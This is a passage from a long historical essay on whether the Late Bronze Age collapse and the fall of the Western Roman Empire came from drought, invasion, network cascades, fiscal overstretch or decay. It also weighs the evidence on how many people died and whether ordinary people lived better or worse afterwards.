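Older accounts treat violence as the main cause. Their maps show almost every important city from Greece to Gaza burning within about fifty years. Archaeologists had reported 153 destructions at 148 sites around 1200 BCE. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, checked these against the excavation reports and rejected 94 of them, or 61%.

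Some destructions attributed to the collapse around 1200 BCE happened earlier. The final palace at Knossos on Crete burned in the fourteenth century BCE, and a fire at Kaman-Kalehöyük in Anatolia that one scholar had placed around 1200 dates to the mid-eighteenth century. Elsewhere, excavators inferred destruction from very little evidence. In Athens, the supposed remains of ruined houses were rubbish dumped on a flight of stairs, and at Maroni-Vournes on Cyprus someone mistook debris from olive pressing for a burnt room. The excavator of Tel Dor, on the coast of Canaan, assumed that the Sea Peoples had destroyed the town, although he noted that he had found no evidence of destruction.

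About 59 destructions remain after this check, so the period was still violent. Excavators found weapons in the ruins of Ugarit and of Midea in Greece. Several of the misdated fires happened only a generation or two later, such as those at Lachish and Azekah in southern Canaan, around 1130 BCE. Millek's dates spread the destruction over more than a century, which fits a series of local wars and accidents better than a single wave of invaders.

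Millek's corrections also weaken the case for some specific causes. Galaitsi and colleagues, who rely on Cline's earlier book *1177 B.C.*, suggest that a revolt may have destroyed Hazor in Canaan, because only the elite quarters burned. Millek dates that fire to about 1250 BCE. Galaitsi and colleagues also list Tell Tweini in Syria as severely destroyed, but Millek finds that most of its buildings did not burn.

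Earthquakes did serious damage in Greece, but people had rebuilt after earlier ones. Ramesses III had good reason to make the Sea Peoples he defeated sound formidable, and Hattusa was already empty when it burned. Hunger may have driven some of the raiders to attack, which would make invasion partly a result of the crisis. Knapp and Manning's caution still seems right, because drought best explains the timing of the Hittite collapse and attack best explains the end of Ugarit, but neither explains why no one in Greece built another palace.

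### Were the states already weak?

If Tainter's theory is right, these states were already losing their ability to cope before the drought or the attackers came. The Hittites may offer some support. If the tree-ring evidence is right, their kingdom had survived another three-year drought in 1494–1492 BCE and lasted almost three centuries more. By 1200 they ruled a far larger empire, with rivalries inside the royal house and among its subject territories. But the later drought followed several decades of dry weather, so it may simply have been harder to survive. The evidence for the earlier drought also comes from fewer trees.

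Manning and colleagues write that the Hittites had cleared land around Hattusa, specialised in herding and come to rely on crops that needed plenty of water. These choices probably increased production in ordinary years and made a long drought more dangerous. They resemble the solutions Tainter describes, in that they created new burdens, but they are not evidence that the returns on complexity had fallen.

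Galaitsi and colleagues make that stronger claim, arguing that by the end of the period, Late Bronze Age states were getting less and less from further investment in palaces, armies and trade. But they offer no measurements of cost or benefit. Some historians doubt that the thirteenth-century evidence from Hattusa points to an approaching crisis. The Late Bronze Age evidence fits Tainter's theory, but it fits equally well with an exceptional drought bringing down a capable state.

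### A model of how failure spread

The argument from precedent also relies on interdependence. Linkov and colleagues tested whether the loss of one or two states could have brought down the rest through the ties between them. Their model has ten nodes: Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittites, western Anatolia and the city of Ugarit.

Political links between these nodes represent friendly relations and defence pacts, and commercial links represent trade in goods such as pottery, metal, glass and ivory. The team graded each link from 1 to 4 and kept only those graded 3 or 4, which left 21 political and 27 commercial links. Ten nodes can have at most 45 links of each kind, so the network is dense. On average, each society has about four political partners and five commercial ones.

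Whether a society stays standing depends on these rules:

- It needs political links to at least two other stable societies.
- At least a third of its original commercial links must still lead to stable societies.
- If it fails either of these tests, the modellers remove it from both networks.

The two networks are interdependent because a society that fails in one is removed from both. A kingdom with all its customers but only one ally would be safe in a model of trade alone. Here it drops out of both networks, so its customers lose a supplier, and one of them may fall below the one-third limit. That customer's allies then lose an ally. Failure can pass back and forth between the networks and reach societies that it would not have reached through trade or diplomacy alone. Linkov and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a state without allies is open to attack, and that a state without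 trade becomes too poor to keep its allies.

For each run, they removed one or more societies at the start, checked the others against the rules, removed any that failed, and repeated the check until nothing more changed. They tried every possible combination of one, two, three and four societies. They measured the damage as

*D* = *N*<sub>r</sub> / (*N* − *N*<sub>i</sub>)

where *N* is the ten societies, *N*<sub>i</sub> the number removed at the start and *N*<sub>r</sub> the number that fell afterwards. If one society goes at the start and takes one more with it, *D* is 1/9, or 11%.

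Removing a single society caused no further collapse in eight of the ten cases and brought down one other society in the remaining two. Removing two at once caused no further collapse for 27 of the 45 possible pairs and brought down one or two other societies for 15. The other three pairs did far more damage. Removing Egypt and Ugarit left only three societies standing, and removing the Hittites together with either Egypt or Ugarit left none.

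Linkov and colleagues set aside the pairing of the Hittites and Egypt because Egypt did not actually collapse. That left the Hittites and Ugarit, which ended at about the same time. Without them, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan lose too many political partners and fall. Mainland Greece and Crete fall next because they lose too much of their trade. Egypt then falls because it has only two of its eight commercial links left, which is too few. Assyria and Babylonia fall last.

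| Society | When it falls in the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hittites and Ugarit | At the start | Both ended, though small Hittite states survived in Syria |
| Western Anatolia | First wave | People rebuilt Troy but left some other towns |
| Cyprus | First wave | Little destruction; new towns and ironworking |
| Canaan | First wave | Egypt withdrew from the south; Phoenician ports on the coast prospered |
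| Mainland Greece | Second wave | Palaces and writing disappeared |
| Crete | Second wave | Linkov and colleagues count it among the failures |
| Egypt | Third wave | Survived, with less territory and power |
| Assyria and Babylonia | Last | Both survived |

### Weaknesses of the model

Linkov and colleagues chose the minimum of two political links because the alternatives gave uninteresting results. Hardly anything disrupted the network when they required only one link, and it fell apart before they had removed anyone when they required three. This is a sensible way to find a model worth studying, but it means the model isn't evidence of how fragile the real network was. The commercial limit matters less, since limits of a third, a half and two thirds all gave similar results.

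The political rule requires each society to have at least two partners, so when only two societies remain, both must fall. In the model, Assyria and Babylonia were therefore certain to collapse after Egypt did, no matter how strong they were or how much they traded with each other. Under these rules, a run can end only with no survivors or with at least three.

The rules also explain the single removals. If the network fell apart when every society needed three political partners, at least one society must have had only two. That society would fall if it lost either one, which is probably why only two of the ten single removals did any harm. Linkov and colleagues identify the two as the Hittites and mainland Greece, but they contradict this in the same passage by giving mainland Greece as an example of a society whose removal does no harm.

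Most of the data come from one book, Cline's *1177 B.C.* Ugarit may appear important in the model partly because many of its documents survive, so historians know far more about its partners than about those of a port whose tablets have perished. The team also wanted a society to fail when it lost its only source of an essential good, but too little information survives about who supplied what. The model therefore treats losing the only supplier of tin the same as losing a buyer of pottery, provided the links are strong enough to be included.

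The model's biggest problem is that its outcome does not match history. Linkov and colleagues dismissed one pair because it required Egypt to fail, yet their preferred run also destroys Egypt, along with Assyria and Babylonia. They reply that these three fell last in the model and suffered least in history. That partly answers the objection, but Cyprus falls in the model's first wave and was one of the successes of the following centuries. The model's societies cannot find new partners, use a substitute for a missing good or manage with less, all of which real societies did.

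Regardless of the historical details, a network can withstand the loss of any single member and still collapse completely after the loss of a particular pair. Someone who tested these ten societies one at a time would never have seen more than 11% damage and would have judged the network safe. Even among the 45 pairs, 42 looked fairly harmless.

This matters more if two members are likely to fail together. Suppose that the Hittites and Ugarit each had a 2% chance of collapsing in a given decade. If those risks were independent, the chance of losing both in the same decade would be 1 in 2,500. But if half of each risk came from a drought that would ruin both, the chance would be about 1 in 100. Such a drought would be a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a weakness. A cascade could then spread the damage to places the drought had not reached. Both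 the Hittites and Ugarit suffered famine, so this combination is plausible. The cascade is unproven, because no one knows whether the two fell close enough together in time.

### How other states survived

Kemp and Cline, in a chapter on systemic risk in the Bronze Age, argue that the loss of important cities disrupted trade and reduced state revenue, which led to more rebellion, migration and war. They also found that no two states survived in the same way. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, an excerpt from his book *After 1177 B.C.*, writes that the Hittites and Mycenaeans collapsed almost completely, the Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient, and the Cypriots and Phoenicians transformed themselves. He rejects calling the whole period merely a transition because the word can hide how much people suffered.

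Assyria kept its government and social order through a century or more of drought and attack. Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* notes that Assyrian royal records from this period document famine, plague and a shrinking population. Assyria had relied on trade but turned to conquest, and by the ninth century BCE it was building a much larger empire. Egypt defeated its invaders and kept its kings, but it lost territory and trade and never regained its former standing.

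The Phoenicians, the Canaanites of the central coast, did better than either. When rival ports fell, they took over the sea routes and traded purple dye and other goods for silver and metals from as far away as Spain. They also spread an alphabet that was easier to learn than the old palace scripts. On Cyprus, soil erosion filled some harbours with silt, and people founded towns in new places. Cypriot metalworkers helped develop ironworking, which reduced dependence on distant suppliers because iron ore was easier to find locally than copper and tin together.

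Part of the Hittite world survived as well. Kemp and Cline attribute this to its modular structure, in which regional rulers in northern Syria already governed their own lands and could carry on without the capital. According to Millek (2020), Carchemish even gained from the collapse, and its king took over the title of Great King. In Greece, each palace had run its own kingdom's economy and administration, so less could continue once the palaces fell.

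It is hard to draw general advice from these cases. The Phoenicians prospered partly because their competitors had gone, and Assyria expanded at its neighbours' expense, so not every state could have done the same. Cline recommends backup systems, self-sufficiency, strong defences and a willingness to innovate, but admits that people who hadn't studied the Bronze Age would probably suggest the same things. The Hittites had built dams, reservoirs, grain stores and military defences, and their state still fell. If it had survived, historians might now credit those preparations.

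## Why did the Western Roman Empire fall while the East survived?

The Roman Empire allows a closer comparison than the Bronze Age kingdoms do. Its two halves had the same laws, the same kind of army and bureaucracy, and for long periods the same emperor. The western half broke up in the fifth century CE, but the eastern half survived. An explanation of the western collapse is therefore incomplete if it applies equally well to the East.

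### From the third-century crisis to 476

The whole empire had nearly broken up two centuries earlier. Between 235 and 284 it had at least 27 recognised emperors, and by Tainter's count at least twice as many usurpers died trying to take their place. The Sasanians, a new dynasty in Persia, heavily defeated Roman armies three times. Gaul, Britain and Spain had their own emperors from 260 to 274. Aurelian reunited the empire, and Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, rebuilt the government with a larger army, more provinces and four rulers, each with his own court.

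These wars also led emperors to live nearer the frontiers, as Lea Niccolai points out in *Why Did Rome Fall?*, a set of short answers by four historians. The city of Rome lost its central place, and after 330 the new capital at Constantinople drew wealth and trade towards the East.

In the late summer of 376, two groups of Goths reached the Danube and asked the emperor Valens for asylum from the Huns, nomads who had come from the steppe. Peter Heather, in *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, asks whether their crossing was a cause or an effect of the empire's collapse. Two years later the Goths destroyed Valens's army at Hadrianople. The main losses in the West came after the division of 395:

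- **406:** Vandals, Alans and other groups cross the Rhine into Gaul.
- **410:** The Gothic leader Alaric sacks Rome, and Britain has to defend itself.
- **418:** Goths settle in Aquitaine, in south-western Gaul.
- **439:** The Vandals take Carthage, the chief city of Roman North Africa.
- **468:** A large fleet, paid for mostly by the East, fails to win Africa back.
- **476:** Odoacer, a commander of barbarian troops in Italy, deposes the last western emperor.

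The loss of Carthage was the fiscal turning point, because North Africa had fed the city of Rome and paid a large part of the West's taxes. Five years later the western emperor Valentinian III imposed a sales tax of one twenty-fourth and publicly admitted that any further tax on landowners or merchants would be devastating. In the twenty years after his death in 455, the Roman army proper shrank to nothing because the government could recruit only in Italy. The government relied on barbarian soldiers instead, and when it could no longer pay them, they demanded land. It refused, so they mutinied and made Odoacer their king.

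### Conquest, soldiers and taxes

Tainter starts the story some six centuries earlier, when the profits of each conquest helped pay for the next. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. When they annexed Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, the state's budget doubled to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million in 63 BCE. Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that the metal lost 36% of its value.

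Conquest stopped being profitable around the time of Augustus, the first emperor (27 BCE–14 CE). The remaining neighbours were either too strong, like Persia, or too poor to repay the cost of an invasion. Later emperors added Britain and Dacia, roughly modern Romania, but these probably never covered their costs. The state now had to pay its garrisons and governors out of each year's harvest. It rarely borrowed, so a long war could empty the treasury. Antoninus Pius left a surplus of 675 million denarii when he died in 161. His successor, Marcus Aurelius, faced a plague and a German war at the same time. He spent the surplus and still had to auction imperial valuables.

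By Tainter's figures, the army had just over 300,000 men before 235, about 400,000 when Diocletian took power and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. The bureaucracy may have doubled under Diocletian and had more than 30,000 members by the fifth century. But the new civil administration cost only about as much as two or three extra legions, when the army had more than thirty. Defence therefore accounted for most of the growth in the late empire's spending.

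Taxes paid for this growth. One writer of the time complained that they had doubled between 324 and 364. Diocletian's system charged fixed amounts on land and people, whatever the harvest, and peasants who owned their fields owed about a third of the crop. After a raid or a drought they had to borrow, and many eventually lost their land to creditors and became tenants, who paid half the crop in rent. If a field was abandoned, officials made the neighbours pay the tax on it. In 422 more than a third of the imperial estates in the province around Carthage lay deserted. Tainter concludes that the government was using up its capital, meaning the fields and the people who worked them, to meet its yearly bills. Some of those people abandoned the government, including a group of Balkan miners who joined the Goths in 378.

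Heather disagrees with Tainter about the state of the economy. He and Niccolai put the empire's total output at its highest in the fourth century, when Tainter says overtaxed farmers were leaving the land. Tainter relied mainly on written sources, especially laws and complaints, and both can mislead. Engelsberg Ideas' *Decline in three dimensions* gives the example of Jerome, a Christian scholar who wrote his most famous laments about the sack of Rome two years after it happened. An earlier lament introduced a huge commentary for which he needed a patron. Laws about deserted land show only that nobody was paying tax on a field, and a well-connected owner could avoid the tax while still farming the land.

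Farmers also deserted land in the eastern half of the empire, which survived. Tainter reports that more than a sixth of the land around Cyrrhus, in Syria, lay deserted in 451, and he says that farmers in Egypt abandoned land as much as farmers anywhere. But Egypt went on supplying Constantinople with grain until the seventh century. Heavy taxes may well have made people poorer and less loyal, but the eastern government imposed them too and survived.

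### What the silver coins show

The standard illustration of Rome's money troubles is the denarius, the silver coin the government used to pay its soldiers. A government short of silver can mix copper into its coins. If it lowers them from pure silver to 80% silver, it can make 25% more coins from the same amount of silver.

| Date | Silver content |
|---|---|
| Before 64 (Augustus to Claudius) | Practically pure |
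| 64 (Nero) | About 80%, then about 90% by 68 |
| 82 (Domitian) | Pure again, then about 90% by 86 |
| 100 (Trajan) | About 80% |
| 193–211 (Septimius Severus) | About 58% |
| 260s (Gallienus) | Under 5%, in the coin that replaced the denarius |

The figures up to the year 100 come from Butcher and Ponting's *The Denarius in the First Century*. They drilled into the coins and analysed the metal inside. The two later figures are Tainter's and rest on older work. According to the Archaeology Data Service's *Analysis of Roman Silver coins, Augustus to the reform of Trajan*, the numismatist David Walker, whose results many historians used, tested only the surface. Roman mints removed copper from the surface to make impure coins look pure, so his percentages came out far too high.

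Tainter's table shows a fairly smooth decline in the silver content of Roman coins from Nero onwards, with a few interruptions. Butcher and Ponting found a sharper first drop and several reversals, including one by Nero, who raised the silver content again before he died. Butcher and Ponting think emperors wanted pure coins and restored them when they could, and that the changing cost of silver may explain some of the reductions.

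In *Debasement and the decline of Rome*, Butcher also questions whether debasement caused the runaway prices of the third century. The silver content fell most between 194 and 270, but the clearest jump in prices came in Egypt in 274–275, and writers of the time hardly mention inflation before then. Egypt had its own silver coinage, so its prices are an imperfect guide to the rest of the empire. Prices did eventually rise. Tainter notes that Diocletian's price edict of 301 allowed 100 denarii for a measure of wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century.

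The coins are good evidence that third-century emperors struggled to pay their armies, but they do little to explain the fall of the West in 476, because the currency had recovered by then. The emperor Constantine had introduced a gold coin, the solidus, which kept its value for seven centuries, and inflation had largely ended by the fifth century.

Roman and Palmer (2019), in *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, combined coins, soldiers and land in one model. Before the division of 395 its main equations are

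*dA*/*dt* = 1,142(*s*/0.5 − 1)

*dL*/*dt* = 326(*A*/200,000 − 1) + 14,276(*s*/0.5 − 1)

*ds*/*dt* = 0.002856(1 − *L*/2,500,000)

where *A* is the number of soldiers, *L* the land in square kilometres, *s* the share of silver in the coins and *t* the time in years. The army grows as long as the coins are more than half silver. A larger army and better coins both lead to more conquest. But once the empire covers more than 2.5 million square kilometres, its upkeep drains silver from the coins. At 3.5 million, for example, the silver content falls by about 11 percentage points a century. The coins eventually become too poor to support the army, and the territory shrinks.

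Roman and Palmer conclude that Marcus Aurelius could have prevented the decline by ending debasement and reducing both army and territory. Their model is weak support for that advice. They derived its equations from sine and cosine curves that roughly resembled the historical records, so the rise and fall was built in from the start. The model also omits Rome's enemies. Marcus Aurelius was fighting German tribes at the time, and a smaller army might have lost him the provinces he was trying to save. The model cannot explain the East's survival either, because Roman and Palmer leave the East out and add the division of 395 themselves rather than deriving it from the model.

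### How lost provinces became lost armies

In Heather's own account, taxes on farmland paid for the army, and the army protected the local landowners who ran the provinces. By about 420, two large confederations had formed inside the western empire, the Visigoths in Aquitaine and the Vandals and Alans in Spain. They had beaten major Roman armies, and they occupied or damaged the land whose taxes would have paid for replacements. Heather estimates that by 425 the West had lost half its central field army, and that a quarter of its provinces no longer produced revenue.

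An imaginary state has ten provinces. Each pays 10 in tax and costs 8 to guard, and the court and central administration cost another 20, so the state can just afford everything. Then invaders take two provinces, and from then on the state also loses any province it can't afford to guard.

| Provinces held | Revenue | Left after central costs | Provinces it can guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
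| 8 | 80 | 60 | 7 |
| 7 | 70 | 50 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The invaders took only two provinces by force. The state lost the rest because its central costs stayed at 20 while fewer provinces shared them. Without those costs, the losses would have stopped at two, since each remaining province would still pay 10 and need only 8 for its defense. Enough spare revenue would also have stopped them. If guarding a province cost 6 instead of 8, the state could lose half its provinces and still defend the others.

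Taxes from the rich lands around the Mediterranean paid for the armies in poorer places such as Britain and the Rhineland, so losing Britain may have cost the treasury little. North Africa provided a great deal of tax and needed few troops before the Vandals arrived, so losing it removed far more revenue than expense.

Tainter describes the same spiral. He and Heather agree that the empire had little in reserve when the spiral began, but they disagree about why. In a dialogue with the Oxford historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, Heather blames Persia. After the third century, about a third of Roman forces had to stay on the Persian frontier, and paying for the enlarged army used up most of the spare revenue (Ward-Perkins and Heather, *The Fall of Rome*, 2005). Tainter considers the enlarged army a failing investment, because the empire spent far more on it and gained no new land, plunder or crops.

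Heather's argument is stronger, because these soldiers, like those in the example of Tainter's curve, prevented losses that the comparison leaves out. Without the larger army, the empire would probably have broken up permanently in the third century, and the army helped delay this in the West for nearly two centuries. Tainter is still right that the larger army left less to spend on the next emergency.

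### Did the government decay from within?

Ramsay MacMullen argued in *Corruption and the Decline of Rome* (1988) that late Roman officials treated public power as something to sell. A man bought his post, then recovered the price by charging people for decisions, favours or protection. Some officers drew the pay of soldiers who had died or deserted, so an army could be large on paper but weak in the field. On this account, the empire suffered from institutional decay, in which offices and regiments still existed but had partly stopped functioning.

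In *How Rome Fell* (2009), Adrian Goldsworthy puts more weight on civil war, pointing out that after 217 the empire seldom went ten years without one. Any successful general might claim the throne, so emperors feared their own commanders and organised the government around their personal safety. Diocletian's smaller provinces fit this pattern, since a governor with less territory had less chance to rebel. Civil wars also killed trained soldiers. Theodosius I won two destructive ones, and he left a badly weakened field army when he died in 395, eleven years before the Rhine crossing.

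Decay and defeat both leave unpaid soldiers and missing taxes, so it is hard to tell which caused the other, though the dates help a little. Officials were already selling their services, and landowners were shielding peasants from tax collectors, in the fourth century, when the West still held most of its frontiers, so the defeats of the fifth century can't have caused either practice. The widespread breakdown of civil services came as the West was losing its provinces, and looks more like a result of defeat. Some usurpers also look more like a result of military failure than a cause. Tainter notes that Gaul supported its own emperors in the third century partly because the central government had failed to protect it.

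Even where decay came first, it may not have decided the outcome. To show that it did, historians would need to know how many soldiers were actually present before 406. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, a long official list of late Roman regiments, doesn't record how many soldiers each had. Heather also observes that fourth-century political conflicts were about who should control the whole empire. Nobody important was trying to leave it, though one might expect that if its institutions had become useless.

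The East survived despite similar corruption. Some of the most vivid complaints about corrupt officers and patrons come from Libanius, who taught rhetoric in the eastern city of Antioch. The emperor Justinian was still trying to stop the sale of governorships in 535, nearly sixty years after the last western emperor had gone. Goldsworthy's explanation, which emphasizes civil war, fits the difference between East and West better, because the West had several serious usurpers between 407 and 425, while the East had a long period without major civil war.

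Douglas Boin, another contributor to *Why Did Rome Fall?*, blames Roman politicians, who he argues preferred losing territory to giving newcomers such as the Goths equal rights. He says Alaric attacked Rome out of frustration after negotiations failed. This helps explain why people who had come for protection ended up fighting the state. But hostility to Goths was also common in the East, where a crowd in Constantinople massacred many of them in 400.

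### Invasion, disease and climate

Ward-Perkins and Heather both reject the idea that internal decline had already doomed the West. They also reject the historian Walter Goffart's view that Roman governments settled the barbarians largely by agreement, in an experiment that got out of hand. If Goffart were right, the empire would have broken up through a series of reasonable bargains and would be an excellent example of structural failure. Heather replies that the Romans opposed every group that entered after 376, with good reason, because losing land meant losing revenue. The western government knew what was happening to it and fought for some seventy years.

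Heather believes there were structural causes, but outside the frontier. He argues that a large, aggressive empire pushes its neighbours to form larger and stronger societies. The Germanic peoples had been doing this since the first century, and the Huns then drove many of them together into Roman territory. Ward-Perkins gives a bigger role to chance. He thinks the West could have survived if a few events had gone differently, though he admits that historians' current preference for explanations based on chance may be a fashion.

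Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* (2017) adds disease and climate to the explanations. The empire had grown during several centuries of warm, fairly wet weather, which began to worsen around 150. A plague that broke out in 165 killed between a quarter and a third of the people in some areas, by one estimate that Tainter uses. Another struck in the mid-third century. Harper also suggests that climate change on the steppe may have prompted the Huns to migrate.

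In a 2018 reply, John Haldon and other historians argued that Harper had drawn confident conclusions from uncertain evidence, especially about how many people the plagues killed. Nobody has reliable death totals, and climate records from one region may not apply to another. The timing is also a problem, because the early plagues struck East and West alike, about three hundred and two hundred years before 476. The worst cold and the worst plague came after 536, when only the East was left to endure them. Disease and climate may have made the whole empire poorer and its enemies more desperate, but they do little to explain why only one half fell.

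### The eastern half as a test

The most obvious difference between the two halves was money. Tainter cites an estimate that the West's budget was a third of the East's, although its northern frontier was more than twice as long. The East therefore had over six times as much revenue for each kilometre of northern frontier. This comparison overstates the East's advantage because it leaves out the Persian border. But wars with Persia were infrequent in the fourth and fifth centuries, and Persia was a single state that an emperor could make treaties with.

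Geography protected the East's tax revenue. Ward-Perkins points out that a narrow band of sea separated the Balkans, which the Goths and Huns raided repeatedly, from the rich provinces of Asia Minor and the Near East. The East kept losing the use of poor provinces while the wealthy ones kept paying taxes. The West had no such barrier. Groups that crossed the Rhine could walk through Gaul to Spain, and the Vandals needed only a short voyage from there to Africa.

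The East also managed its invaders better, or passed them on to the West. Alaric moved west after the mid-390s. Gainas, a Gothic general who had gained supreme command in Constantinople, soon died. In the 480s the emperor Zeno persuaded the Gothic king Theodoric to leave the Balkans and invade Italy, as Weapons and Warfare's *Decline and fall?* recounts. Some of this was skill and some was luck, which came partly at the West's expense. Alaric's departure contributed to the West's fall, so the two halves are not independent cases.

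Williams and Friell, in *The Survival of the Eastern Roman Empire*, call it misleading to see the East's survival as inevitable. The Goths killed an eastern emperor at Hadrianople, and the failed expedition of 468 cost the eastern treasury an enormous sum. If events had gone worse, the East might have fallen too, and historians might now be attributing its fall to structural weaknesses.

Tainter argues that because the East was richer and had fewer enemies, its complexity cost less relative to what people could pay and protected them better, so its marginal returns were higher. Some evidence suggests that the burden was lighter, since Valens stopped the rise in eastern taxes and later reduced them a little, while western taxes stayed heavy. Tainter also argues that the East could not collapse, because when a state has a strong rival next door, as the East had in Persia, a failing government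 leads to conquest by the rival and not to a simpler society. He calls neighbours of similar strength that compete in this way peer polities.

This answer preserves the theory but leaves it explaining much less. If the same offices, laws and armies brought good returns in one half of the empire and poor returns in the other, then wealth and geography made the difference. Complexity still matters because the cost of defending and governing the whole empire had reduced its reserves, but whether those reserves were enough depended on which provinces paid taxes, how well the sea protected them and who attacked. Someone who measured only the growth of the army and bureaucracy around 390 would have had no good reason to predict that the West would fall and the East would survive.

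Justinian's wars in the sixth century also bear on Tainter's claim that a simpler order can be cheaper. Tainter writes that North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, then declined again when Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. Italy suffered more. Its senate kept meeting after 476 and still helped to govern Rome and central Italy under barbarian kings. Michele Salzman, writing alongside Niccolai, dates the true fall of Rome to the reconstruction after Justinian's Gothic War of 535–554. During that reconstruction, Justinian gave the senators' high offices to soldiers and easterners and passed some of their civic duties to bishops. The senate's last recorded meeting was in 603.

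## How deadly and how frequent were such collapses?

No one counted the dead in the eastern Mediterranean after 1200 BCE or in the western Roman provinces. Archaeologists estimate population mostly from houses, graves and broken pottery, which are much better evidence of where people lived than of how they died.

### From empty sites to deaths

The number of occupied sites in Greece appears to have fallen from about 320 in the thirteenth century BCE to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh, according to Anthony Snodgrass's *The Dark Age of Greece* (1971). In South Etruria, just north of Rome, archaeologists surveying ploughed fields found far fewer farms from the fifth and sixth centuries CE than from the first and second. Kemp writes in *Goliath's Curse* that the population of the city of Rome fell from around 1 million to 30,000.

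If the population of Greece had fallen in proportion to the site counts, it would have shrunk by seven-eighths. Over two centuries that is a loss of about 1% a year, which doesn't require a massacre or a famine. For example, a district of 1,000 people might have 40 births and 40 deaths a year. If births fall to 36 per thousand because couples marry later or women eat less well, about 550 people remain after 150 years, even though people die no younger than before.

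Migration probably explains much of the fall in Rome's population. Romans ate grain from North Africa, and after the Vandals took Carthage the city could no longer feed so many people. Deaths outnumbered births in most large pre-industrial cities, so these cities also shrank whenever newcomers stopped arriving. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within about fifty years of its first troubles in the twelfth century, and Kemp describes people leaving it.

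People who leave a city for scattered farms are also harder for archaeologists to find. Kemp points out that about 90% of the population were farmers even at the height of the Roman Empire, yet archaeologists know most about palaces and city centres. Surveys date farms by their pottery, so they may miss families that ate from wooden bowls or from rough local pots that no one can date. Since the collapse cut off the trade in datable pottery, some farms that seem to have been abandoned may still have been occupied.

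Plague makes the Roman figures even harder to interpret. Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, while Justinian's army was fighting in Italy. Some historians believe it killed close to half the population, but Lee Mordechai, Merle Eisenberg and colleagues argued in 2019 that its effects were much smaller. If archaeologists can date a farm's abandonment only to the sixth century, they can't tell whether its people died of plague, fled the war or left because they had lost their market. The plague also struck the eastern provinces, whose government survived, so its victims should not be counted as deaths from the fall of the West.

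Written accounts of mass death also need caution. Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt when the Old Kingdom broke up around 2181 BCE, claimed in his tomb inscription that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and that people were eating their children. Kemp finds signs of drought but little evidence of mass starvation, and he notes that Ankhtifi had reason to present himself as his people's savior. But famine victims seldom leave distinctive graves, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out a serious famine. The populations of Greece and parts of the Roman West almost certainly fell, perhaps by a great deal, but no one knows how many people died early.

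### Did ordinary people lose?

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states kept their farmers partly by force, and that many people may have lived better once a state broke up into smaller communities. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* reports that the book overturned some of Kemp's assumptions about human nature. Kemp now argues that collapse often freed people from taxes and forced labour. After the Old Kingdom ended, for instance, ordinary Egyptians had more and richer tombs. Kemp also notes that most of the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a later poem famous for its picture of chaos, complains about poor people acquiring property and servants speaking freely.

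Kemp's main physical evidence is height, which reflects diet and disease in childhood. People in the regions Rome would later rule were growing taller before it conquered them. He says that by the end of the western empire they were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if that trend had continued, and that Mediterranean people grew taller again only after Rome declined. The eight-centimetre figure compares skeletons with a projection, which assumes that heights would have kept rising for centuries.

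A larger study of Roman bones by Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) did find that health worsened as the population grew and improved as it fell. Other signs of well-being, including evidence of a better diet, moved the opposite way. Jongman and his co-authors attribute the worse health to disease, which spread more easily when people lived close together and traded over long distances. A reader quotes the historian Bret Devereaux's account of the study in a reply to *The people's history of collapse*, Jehn's (2025) summary of Kemp's book. Devereaux adds that rich Romans often cremated their dead, so the surviving skeletons may overrepresent the poor.

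Evidence that survivors of a collapse lived better, such as taller skeletons, cannot show that few people died. If half the people in a valley die, the survivors have twice as much land each, and their children may grow taller. Wages rose after the Black Death for a similar reason.

In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that under the empire even fairly humble Italian households had tiled roofs and well-made pottery. After the western empire fell, both became rare in much of the West, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel. Farm animals also became smaller, which suggests poorer farming. Peasants as well as senators had owned these goods, so their disappearance is hard to dismiss as a loss only for the rich.

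The two sides partly measure different things. Someone can be free of a tax collector and less exposed to disease while living under a leaking roof. They also disagree less about Rome than it first seems. In Jehn's summary of Kemp, the fall of the western empire was bad for much of its population, especially where people had come to depend on a large market. A farmer who grew one crop for sale had to learn to produce everything else when the buyers disappeared. Kemp contrasts a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, who could have seen towns, coins and soldiers all vanish by the time she was sixty, with an aristocrat in southern France who noticed little change except that he paid his taxes to someone else.

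Bones from Thessaloniki, in the surviving eastern half of the empire, offer a rough comparison. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* estimates that remaining life expectancy at age twenty was 24.4 years before Roman rule, 21.9 under Rome and 20.3 in the early Byzantine period. This fits Kemp's view that Roman rule was bad for health, though the change is small and comes from one city. The estimates also show that health did not improve there while the state lasted. Without a similar series from a western city, no one can tell whether collapse would have improved it.

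Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. A decade later maternal deaths had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Most indicators had improved even relative to neighbouring countries, though schooling got worse. But comparing the years before and after leaves out the famine of 1992, which by common estimates killed more than 200,000 people. Somalis could also receive food aid and money from abroad, unlike people in Mycenaean Greece.

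### Collapse or transformation?

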